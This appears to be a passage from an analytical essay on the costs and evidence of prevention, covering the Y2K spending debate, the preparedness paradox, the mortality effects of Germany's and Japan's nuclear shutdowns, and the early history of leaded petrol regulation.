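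Very little went wrong when 2000 began. In the first hours, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. An Australian government report later mentioned a Slovenian magazine with an incorrect publication date. Programmes that governments had planned to run for years closed within months.

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

| Spending | Estimate | Who gave it |
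|---|---|---|
| Australian federal government | A$544 million | The government's Year 2000 Project Office |
| All of Australia | A$12 billion | Ian Campbell, a parliamentary secretary, in a 2000 press release |
| Worldwide | About US$300 billion | The Conversation, without saying who calculated it |
| Worldwide | Up to US$500 billion | Quiggin, also without saying who calculated it |

Quiggin suspects the A$12 billion estimate is too high. The federal government is a large part of the Australian economy and checked its systems more thoroughly than most, yet it accounts for less than a twentieth of the total. The worldwide figures are probably even less reliable.

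### Quiggin's case against the spending

Schubert saw a disaster that people may have averted, but Quiggin thinks most of the money spent achieved little. He accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems, and that a few critical systems needed a vigorous effort. For everything else he favours *fix on failure*, which means repairing a program when it goes wrong, as organisations do with most other bugs. He therefore argues that the predicted collapse was a false alarm and that prevention was excessive even where the fault was real.

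Quiggin's main evidence is that those who did little to prepare mostly avoided trouble. Italy, for example, had plenty of computers but no serious problems. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few problems, if any. The US council suggested that less prepared countries had escaped because they relied less on technology. He calls this explanation absurd for a country like Italy. If anything, he argues, less advanced countries should have suffered more, because they used more of the old software that was supposed to be at risk.

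Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before 2000. Many accounting systems look ahead, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some failures should have come early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of them in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

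The lack of serious failures in 1999 is a good argument against a general collapse in 2000 but a weaker one against a few serious failures. If failures are independent, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in a year when three are expected. So a quiet 1999 can't rule out an expected number of about three for that year, or about six for 2000. How accounting systems performed is also little guide to equipment that depends on the current time, and many of the organisations had presumably started their repairs.

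Quiggin argues that embedded systems that couldn't run without the right date would have been failing for years, because a chip loses the date whenever it loses power, for example when someone changes a battery. Programmers had also been making mistakes with leap years since the 1960s, and none had caused a failure serious enough to become well known.

The US council reported surveys in which more than 70% of companies said they had experienced glitches from the bug before 2000, almost all of which the public never noticed. Some people took this as proof that the fault was everywhere, but Quiggin thinks it shows that companies could fix the fault after it appeared without much harm.

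### The programmers' reply

The Conversation argues that people who prepared also protected those who did not, because software companies distributed their repairs worldwide. A school in Italy or a small firm in Russia could receive corrected software without a plan of its own. If so, these places had a quiet January partly because of spending elsewhere.

Quiggin answers that officials had insisted organisations needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, which makes little sense if a few suppliers could solve the problem for everyone. He adds that if waiting for other countries' repairs worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too. The second answer is fair as advice to Australia, though somebody still had to write the repairs. The protection argument is also limited because a supplier can send out a new version of a standard program but can't repair software that a bank wrote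 for itself. Neither side discusses this limit much.

In a comment on Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, one programmer attributed the quiet outcome partly to there being fewer vulnerable systems than people had thought, and partly to programmers having fixed the worst ones well in advance. This matters for Quiggin's comparisons, because if organisations repair their most dangerous systems first, it isn't surprising that the ones they leave alone keep working. Italy also did some work on its critical systems, so its experience shows the effect of roughly the policy Quiggin recommends rather than the effect of doing nothing.

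Other commenters described faults they had seen or expected. One had worked on software for medical laboratories, including a company that tested samples for millions of patients in Queensland. His team found date faults that would have affected the company's work. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure could have harmed patients. Another commenter suspected that Australia's welfare system would have failed to pay large numbers of people, perhaps for hours or days. These are anonymous recollections, and the second is a guess, but they are more specific than the "ample evidence" that The Conversation mentions but doesn't describe.

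Quiggin replied that such stories confirmed his view. He thought large organisations with date-critical systems were right to act, but that the programmers who worked for them seemed unconcerned about the costs to everyone else. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, but official advice was to check even its microwave ovens. One commenter remembered filling in a compliance form for a calculator program that did not use the date.

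Whether it is worth looking for a fault in advance depends on how rare the fault is and how much damage it would do. Another programmer recalled that a team might check 100 systems and find nothing, then find a fault in the 101st that could be trivial or far-reaching. If each check cost $1,000, finding that fault would cost about $101,000. That would be a small price to protect a national payments system, but far too much to spend on a fax machine.

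It is likely that programmers averted real harm in a limited number of critical systems and that many other organisations spent more on prevention than they needed to. It is unknown how much of the money went to necessary repairs and how much to unneeded ones. The evidence that there would have been no worldwide collapse even without repairs is stronger than the evidence about what would have happened at any particular bank or hospital.

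### The preparedness paradox

Many people who worked on the repairs resent hearing that the problem was exaggerated. If it was not exaggerated, their success removed the evidence that the work was needed. This effect is called the preparedness paradox.

A forum post from 2026 restates the paradox with the year 2000 problem as its main example. Its author argues that civilisation depends on constant maintenance that people rarely notice. In the author's view, people who call the bug overblown mistake a problem that others prevented for one that was never real. The author worries that people will stop funding such work, and urges those who do it to explain publicly what the risk was, what they did and what would have happened otherwise.

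A reader asked how anyone could know that the bug had not been exaggerated. If a few systems had failed disastrously, people could have used them to estimate how much the repairs achieved elsewhere. Since none did, an exaggerated problem would explain the outcome as well as successful repairs would. The author called the question reasonable, and said the post was aimed at people who think the problem was entirely made up, not at those who doubt that the response needed to be so large.

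The paradox describes a mistake people make about dangers that were real, so it can't be used to show that the year 2000 problem was one of them. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said shortly after the date passed that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done more than they had by about 1998. Since people did do more, the quiet January of 2000 doesn't show whether he was right.

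Money wasted on prevention can also look well spent when no trouble follows, just as useful prevention can look unnecessary. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended full repairs could attribute the lack of trouble to their success.

### What would settle the dispute

Simple arithmetic shows why Italy and the small firms matter so much to the argument. Suppose someone initially thinks the bug was equally likely to be a serious danger or an exaggerated one. A quiet January would be certain if the danger was exaggerated. If it was serious, the chance of a quiet January would depend on who had prepared, and the figures used here for that chance are invented.

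| Who had a quiet January | Chance of this if the danger was serious | Probability that it was serious, given the quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared countries | 90% | 47% |
| Unprepared countries with no outside help | 20% | 17% |
| Unprepared countries using software repaired elsewhere | 70% | 41% |

Learning that little went wrong in prepared countries barely changes the starting figure of 50%, but learning the same about unprepared countries changes it a great deal, unless other people's repairs protected them. The most useful evidence would therefore come from software that suppliers could not have repaired from abroad, such as payroll or billing programs that organisations wrote themselves. If those programs ran well in January 2000 without any repairs, Quiggin is right about them. If they failed, we would need to know how long the failures lasted and how much they cost.

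Researchers can also test what would have happened without the repairs, which is rarely possible for an averted disaster. Programmers often looked for faults by setting a test system's clock past 1999 and seeing what broke. Researchers could have collected these results, or tested a sample of old programs themselves, and recorded how serious each fault was and how long it took to fix. They could not have reproduced a chain of failures across thousands of organisations, but they could have counted the failures that might have started one.

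Australia's official account of its year 2000 programme consisted of a 17-page report and a press release, neither of which compared costs with benefits. The US council's final report had about 30 pages and mostly summarised the council's own activities. According to that report, failures were hard to count because small firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly.

Quiggin explains the lack of interest through incentives. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money, but would take the blame if something went wrong. Lawsuits made this worse, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that had ignored a well-known risk. A manager who spent too much faced almost no risk. Quiggin thinks these incentives help explain why the response was largest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on such lawsuits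 and alarming reports from the United States spread quickly. Once nearly everyone had supported the spending, few people wanted to find out whether it had been worthwhile.

A similar problem will arise in January 2038. Many Unix systems have stored the time as the number of seconds since 1 January 1970, and those that use a signed 32-bit number will then reach the largest value they can store. Programmers are already replacing these systems. If they keep unrepaired copies and record what fails, people debating whether the repairs were needed could have much better evidence than they had after 2000.

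### What voters reward

The year 2000 problem shows how organisations can have reasons to do too much, but elected officials often have reasons to do too little. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on natural disasters. It combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending, to test whether the party did better in a county when it had received more money than usual, after allowing for national trends.

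From 1985 to 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the incumbent president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

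Yet preparedness seems to have been good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented an average of about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These estimates are uncertain, and the statistical margin of error on the first runs from roughly $1.60 to $13. Further spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar if governments had already chosen the most urgent projects.

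The two researchers also looked at why voters behaved this way, and found that voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it funded collective work such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending mostly goes to shared protection such as flood defences. Shortsightedness in the usual sense did not seem to be the cause, because spending in the year before an election won no more votes than spending over three years.

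A frightening event can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

Voters may be more willing to pay for prevention than officials think. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), people in a survey allocated 48% to preparedness, far more than the United States spends on it, and majorities supported prevention regardless of party. But it is easier to support prevention in a survey than to remember it at an election, and voters can reward officials only for prevention they notice.

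The year 2000 problem was much easier to notice than a stronger levee. It also had a deadline, so officials serving in 1999 could not leave it to their successors. A diffuse harm has no deadline, and an official who ignores one will often have left office before the damage becomes obvious.

Officials may lose credibility by giving correct warnings. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit they later give the person who made it. For example, few people credit the treaty that protected the ozone layer with preventing skin cancers.

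Levmore (2026) illustrates the idea in *Capital Markets and Oracles* with a teacher who warns a student that he will fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, so the warning looks wrong. Other students may then ignore the teacher's next warning, even though it is just as accurate. This is a self-defeating forecast that also damages the forecaster's reputation. A politician who expects the same treatment may spend too little on precautions.

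Levmore doubts that this always happens. Officials have a reason to prepare for a disaster, since failing to do so can end their careers. People may also value a precaution for its own sake, as the student might be glad to have learned the material. Some organisations probably felt that way about replacing their old computers before 2000. An official can also give a conditional forecast instead, though Levmore, like Schubert, thinks a plain prediction of doom is more likely to make people act.

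He suggests borrowing to pay for precautions that will mostly benefit future citizens, who would later repay the debt, much as tolls can repay the cost of a bridge. Unlike drivers, who can see the bridge, these taxpayers would be paying for the prevention of a disaster they never saw.

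## Nuclear power

Quiggin thought most of the money spent on the year 2000 problem was wasted. Critics of nuclear safety policy make the more serious claim that precautions against reactor accidents have killed people. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms and burns nothing, so it emits almost no air pollution. Its worst failure is a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats, melts and may release radioactive material. Smoke from a coal plant contains fine particles that damage the hearts and lungs of people downwind. A country that replaces nuclear power with coal therefore trades the risk of a conspicuous accident for harm that is spread across many people and is harder to notice.

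*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, argues that attention to nuclear risk after the Fukushima accident may have hidden the larger danger of air pollution. It cites a World Health Organization estimate that fine particles kill 7 million people a year. Much of that pollution comes from cooking fires, traffic and factories, so the estimate doesn't measure how many deaths reactors could prevent.

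### Deaths from the three accidents

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation, and nobody has established that it killed anyone. According to *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018), researchers at Penn State College of Medicine reported in 2017 a possible correlation between the accident and thyroid cancers in the surrounding counties. Such a correlation is weak evidence that the accident caused the cancers.

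The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 killed about 30 people within a few months, most of them from acute radiation sickness. Estimates of the later deaths vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments, estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. A report for a Green member of the European Parliament put the total at 30,000 to 60,000.

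Researchers cannot count the deaths directly, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, and a few thousand extra cases can't be detected among the many millions that Europe would have had anyway. Instead, they take the risk observed at high doses, assume that it shrinks in proportion at low ones, and multiply by the number of people exposed. If very small doses are harmless, the true figure is much lower. So although the accident was extremely salient, most of the deaths it may have caused are a diffuse harm.

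A tsunami disabled the cooling at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, and the government has attributed one later death, from lung cancer, to radiation. It has also linked about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the stress and disruption that followed the disaster. Many of those who died were elderly people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. Some evacuation was clearly sensible, but these deaths suggest that moving so many frail people did more harm than the radiation.

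To compare energy sources fairly, we have to divide the deaths each one causes by the electricity it produces. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson did this for Europe in *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007). Their figures appear below next to rates calculated from a later study of Germany. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to supply very roughly 300,000 European homes for a year.

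| Source | Deaths per TWh, Europe | Deaths per TWh, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Lignite (soft brown coal) | 33 | 26 |
| Hard coal | 25 | 32 |
| Gas | 3 | 9 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | not estimated |

Markandya and Wilkinson thought their pollution figures could be about four times too high or too low. Their nuclear figure includes very little for Chernobyl. But the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh in total, so even 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would add only 0.6 deaths per TWh. Nuclear power would still be safer than gas and far safer than coal.

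### Germany's closures as a worked calculation

On 15 March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident began, the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline. They never reopened, and two more had closed by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) tried to estimate the consequences. The timing made this easier, because the government was responding to public fear and political pressure, not to a change in the cost of running the reactors.

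German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison of coal use would have shown almost no change. But over the same years Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity, which should have reduced the need for coal. The extra deaths came from coal that Germany would otherwise have stopped burning, so they never showed up as a noticeable increase.

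To estimate how much coal that was, the economists trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it about 4.5 million hourly records of each power plant's output, along with demand, weather, fuel prices and the plant's characteristics. They treated each border connection as another power plant so that the model could also predict imports. Then they ran the model twice, once with the closures and once assuming the closed reactors had kept running at 80% of capacity.

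The model was only moderately accurate for single hours, explaining 61% of the variation in data not used to train it. For yearly averages, which matter more here, it explained 93%. Its predictions of plant output also matched changes in pollution at nearby monitoring stations about as well as the real output did.

Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out the yearly results. The last two columns below come from subtracting one scenario from the other.

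| Source | With closures (TWh) | Without closures (TWh) | Change (TWh) | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 | – |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 | 905 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 | 155 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 | 73 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 | 9 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 | – |

Germany lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Coal replaced about two thirds of this, and gas and reduced exports made up most of the rest. The extra pollution killed about 1,140 people a year, or roughly 21 per TWh lost. This estimate excludes deaths from any fuel Germany's neighbours burned to replace the electricity they no longer received.

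These deaths are a countervailing risk, like the extra road deaths after 11 September 2001. Whether the precaution was worthwhile depends on how many deaths it prevented. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents at the highest level of the international severity scale, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident killed 16,000 people, the expected toll would be 16 deaths a year.

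The closures would therefore have saved lives overall only if German reactors were about seventy times as dangerous as this record suggests, for example if accidents were ten times as likely and seven times as deadly. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and Germany is more densely populated than the country around Chernobyl, but the risk could be many times higher than estimated and the closures would still not have saved lives overall.

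Nuclear accidents also cost money. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, put the emergency response and decontamination after Chernobyl at about $68 billion. In an early version of their study, Jarvis and his colleagues put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, of which, according to the Washington Examiner, $8.7 billion was for deaths from pollution. According to ACSH, an American advocacy group, they valued the benefits of avoiding accidents and waste storage at about $200 million a year, and at only $2 billion even with a price per unit of electricity far above any in the literature.

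The economists later lowered their estimate. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The earlier figure of 1,140 deaths may therefore be too high, unless the estimate fell mainly because they placed a lower value on each life. They still conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

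The weakest part of any such estimate is the guess about what would have happened otherwise. The early version mostly assumed that only the reactors would have been different. But the closures may have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, in which case some of that clean electricity should count as a benefit of the closures. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports remained the main replacements even after accounting for this.

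The number of deaths caused by the phase-out depends heavily on what replaced nuclear power. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for a campaign group that supports nuclear power, attributes 98% of the replacement to coal. At the German death rate for hard coal, that would mean about 1,650 deaths a year. If gas had replaced all the lost output, the number would be nearer 480, and with wind and solar it would be close to zero. Germany could also have closed reactors and coal plants together and paid for more imports and renewables, so its tolerance of coal is partly to blame, along with its fear of reactors.

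In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the closures. Deschenes points out that opposition to nuclear power in Germany goes back to the 1970s, that many people remembered the fear after Chernobyl, and that it is hard to trace a death from dirty air to a particular power station.

### Electricity prices and cold weather in Japan

After Fukushima, Japan stopped all its reactors and replaced them largely with imported fossil fuels. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that the switch made electricity more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less.

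Prices rose more in some regions than in others because some of Japan's regional power companies had relied much more on reactors. The researchers could therefore test whether cold weather became deadlier where prices rose most. This is better than comparing the whole country before and after 2011, because the earthquake, the tsunami and the recession that followed could also have affected deaths. The result could still be misleading if something else made cold weather more dangerous where prices rose most.

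In a working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the three economists estimated that higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the published article claims only that halting nuclear power increased deaths in very cold weather. The comparison with the accident doesn't show that Japan made the wrong decision, because stopping the other reactors couldn't prevent any deaths from Fukushima. The relevant comparison is with the number of deaths a second accident would have caused, multiplied by the chance of one.

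That chance may have seemed high in the spring of 2011. An earthquake and tsunami had just overwhelmed a plant whose owner had considered it safe, and Japan had dozens of other reactors, many of them on the coast. Stopping them long enough to check their defences is easier to justify than keeping most of them closed for years. The government might also have avoided some of the deaths by subsidising winter heating while they were closed.

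### Reactors that countries never built

Germany and Japan closed existing reactors. If fear of accidents also stopped countries from building new ones, the effect on air pollution could be much larger, but it is much harder to measure.

Makarin and his colleagues examined 34 countries that have ever had nuclear power. They compared how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after Chernobyl, allowing for permanent differences between countries and, in some versions, for income or each country's own trend. After the accident, the average country gained 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before. In democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, the drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year. In other countries it was at most about 0.3.

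This design can't separate the effect of Chernobyl from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Every country heard about the accident, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. A reactor also takes many years to plan and build, so one due to open in 1987 would have been ordered in the 1970s. If the number of new reactors fell immediately, it can't have been because utilities stopped ordering them after Chernobyl. An earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reports that construction delays increased in democracies, which would partly explain an immediate fall.

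The economists have more detailed evidence on why democracies reacted so strongly. They matched donations from fossil fuel companies to more than 37,000 votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, politicians who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power, but afterwards they were less likely to, especially when the vote was close. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also began publishing more articles against nuclear power than other newspapers did.

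After Chernobyl, British members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy than their colleagues, including other Labour members. They did not speak more often about other questions of public safety, which suggests that concern for coal jobs was at least part of the reason. In the terms of Kuran and Sunstein's account of how fears spread, the coal and oil interests were availability entrepreneurs, people who publicize a danger to advance their own agenda, and their audience was already frightened.

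The American results don't prove that the money changed votes, because companies might have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But the results do make it less likely that public fear affected policy on its own. The same accident might have had a smaller effect in a country with no coal industry to make use of it, and Qian reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large.

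The economists used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affected nearby air pollution. They combined this with a standard estimate of how much pollution shortens life, and concluded that the decline in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl had caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

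The American figure is about half a year of life for every person in the country, which seems very high given how many other things pollute American air. The estimate also attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl. The researchers say it should not be taken literally, and they could not calculate how many lives the reactors that were never built would have put at risk. It is better to treat the 318 million as a sign that the effect could be large than as a measurement of it.

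They also found that, with few new reactors opening, countries kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Older reactors are more likely to have accidents, so building fewer new ones added some nuclear risk and did not necessarily reduce the overall danger of accidents.

### How much fear was to blame

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes the accident as only one reason for nuclear power's difficulties, and the history of American orders supports this. Utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high and construction costs were rising. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) considers long licensing procedures an important cause of cost overruns, but gives more weight to plentiful, cheap oil and gas.

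In Italy, the government stopped work on a new plant after Chernobyl and a large demonstration, and the country closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Public fear may not fully explain the closures. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes decades of poor planning and political intrigue before the accident, and suggests that politicians used the referendum to get out of a programme that was already failing.

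Cost and fear are difficult to separate, because fear can raise costs. Makarin and his colleagues describe regulators who introduced new requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Companies have abandoned 90 reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. When a utility abandons a reactor because of the expense, this is recorded as an economic decision, even if public opposition caused much of the expense.

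*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compared American states to look for this effect. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. At the time, several leading environmentalists openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. The study describes its results as suggestive, because those states might also have had higher wages or other differences that affected nuclear plants in particular.

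One American think tank calculated that regulation costs the average nuclear plant about $60 million a year. For a large reactor, which produces about 8 TWh a year, that is less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. Construction delays matter more than these running costs, because a company pays interest on billions of dollars before it can sell any electricity.

Strict regulation may also explain nuclear power's good safety record. *Energy Realpolitik* attributes the industry's safety to the requirements regulators imposed after accidents. Flaws in the design of Chernobyl's reactor contributed to the explosion there. Afterward, engineers improved the remaining reactors of that design, and the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its safety rules. These changes may have prevented another explosion, so the preparedness paradox could apply here too.

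This objection weakens the claim that American regulators could safely have relaxed their rules, because nobody knows how many accidents looser rules would have allowed. It applies less to criticism of Germany's decision to close its reactors, which already met strict standards and had a safety record that reflected them. Closing them gave up both their electricity and the return on the money spent making them safe.

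Waste and weapons complicate the calculation further. The cost of storing waste, as economists have estimated it, is small compared with the deaths from coal, but storage requires trusting institutions to guard or bury the material for a very long time. Closing a reactor also does not remove the waste it has already produced. None of the three economic studies estimates the cost of the risk that civil nuclear technology will help a country build a bomb. Germany already had the technology, so closing its reactors hardly changed this risk. The risk could be important if the world built hundreds more reactors, some in countries that had never had one, because one nuclear war could kill more people than cleaner air had saved.

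The argument that prevention went too far is strongest where a country closed working reactors while still burning coal, as Germany did. It is weaker for Japan, which had good reason to stop its reactors for a time, and weakest for the worldwide slowdown in construction, where fear, costs and cheap fuel all contributed.

### Restarts and reversals

Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power, but worldwide capacity continued to rise after the accident (GZERO Media, 2026).

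Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025, the same week that Belgium's parliament repealed a law requiring the country to give up nuclear power. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024. In January 2026 Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the accident.

In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could reopen it. That reactor had run for decades after the accident at the neighboring reactor, and closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump called for ten large new reactors to be under construction by 2030 and ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications within 18 months. Makarin and his colleagues say approval usually takes six to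 seven years.

Cheaper approval won't necessarily make reactors affordable. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were the first in decades that an American company had both started and finished. Their original budget was $14 billion, but they cost more than $30 billion.

Air pollution seems to have had little to do with these changes of policy, though coal smoke had been killing people all along. Deschenes wrote in 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made dependence on imported fuel the more urgent worry, and that South Korea had paused its plans to give up nuclear power for that reason. More recently, technology companies have wanted a steady supply of electricity for their data centres. Governments became more willing to accept the risk of an accident once they had something else to fear.

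## Leaded petrol

Nuclear power and coal differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much salience affected how governments treated them. Leaded petrol allows a closer comparison, because one substance, tetraethyl lead, did both kinds of harm. In the factories that made it, the concentrated liquid made workers delirious and killed some of them. In car exhaust, it spread small amounts of lead over whole populations and slightly damaged the brains of generations of children. American officials proposed strict rules against the first harm within three years of the first deaths, but did little about the second for half a century.

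### An additive and its casualties

When engineers of the 1910s raised the compression in car engines to get more power, the fuel burned too violently and the engine made a knocking noise. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors, working under the research chief Charles Kettering, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped the knock. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that the team knew of other additives, at least one of them technically better, but treating a gallon of petrol with lead would cost only a penny. Midgley calculated that the lead additive could earn about $36 million a year.

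Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe how the service responded. One official suggested experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General then asked the manufacturers whether they had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had thought about it very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

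Workers began dying that September. By the autumn of 1924, seven had died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and DuPont's at Deepwater, New Jersey, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. So many men at Deepwater hallucinated insects that workers called the plant the House of the Butterflies. In late October, five men died within days at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Some had become so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. Another 35 of the 49 people who worked in their section fell seriously ill. Counts of the deaths at all three sites range from 11 to about 19.

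Bayway was across the harbour from New York, which had the most competitive newspapers in the world. In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik (1994) counted about 124 articles on the subject in the city's daily papers between 1924 and 1926. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned leaded petrol. The earlier deaths at Deepwater had been just as gruesome, but a local editor told the New York Times that DuPont suppressed news about the plant. So even a sudden, horrible harm can go unnoticed if the only people who see it depend on the company responsible.

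Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and poison gas expert, became the best-known critic of the fuel. He first told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in passers-by. He had thought cars would carry the additive at full strength, and he corrected himself within days when he learned that petrol diluted it about a thousandfold. From then on he warned of slow poisoning from lead dust. In a speech in April 1925, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes, he predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

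### The federal inquiry

The US Bureau of Mines had been testing the exhaust on animals with money from General Motors. By the summer of 1924, the Ethyl Corporation, which the manufacturers had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve the results before publication. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Critics, including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading American authority on lead, pointed out that the investigators had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street or a garage.

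Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference about it in Washington on 20 May. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said there that no federal law gave his service authority over such substances, even if they were harmful. Henderson pointed out that the law would have protected people if petrol had been a food.

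The fuel's defenders relied on its record so far. In *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (The World, 1925), Midgley cited immense sales without bad effects. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, told the conference that 27 months of use should have revealed any poisonings. This was good evidence that the exhaust did not poison people quickly, but no evidence about a poison that accumulates over many years. Hamilton thought the factories were the easier problem. She asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" and doubted that any measure could protect the public.

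At the conference's request, Cumming appointed seven medical scientists to investigate and asked them to report by January if possible. Their main evidence came from examinations of 252 people in Ohio:

| Group | Number examined |
|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 |
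| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the second group had used leaded petrol for about two years. Examiners found some stippling, a pattern of dots in red blood cells that indicates lead exposure, but no obvious cases of lead poisoning from the fuel. They also asked health officials, union leaders and the workers whether they had heard of anyone it had injured. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at the time, provided that the states regulated the fuel properly.

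The study was too small to support much confidence. Only 134 of the people examined worked with leaded petrol outside a factory. If the fuel had visibly poisoned one in 100 such people, the examiners would have had about a 26% chance of finding no cases. If it had visibly poisoned one in 1,000, the chance would have been about 87%. They examined no children, and none of their tests could have detected slower learning.

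The committee also needed to know how much lead people would breathe. One member made a very tentative estimate from an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.

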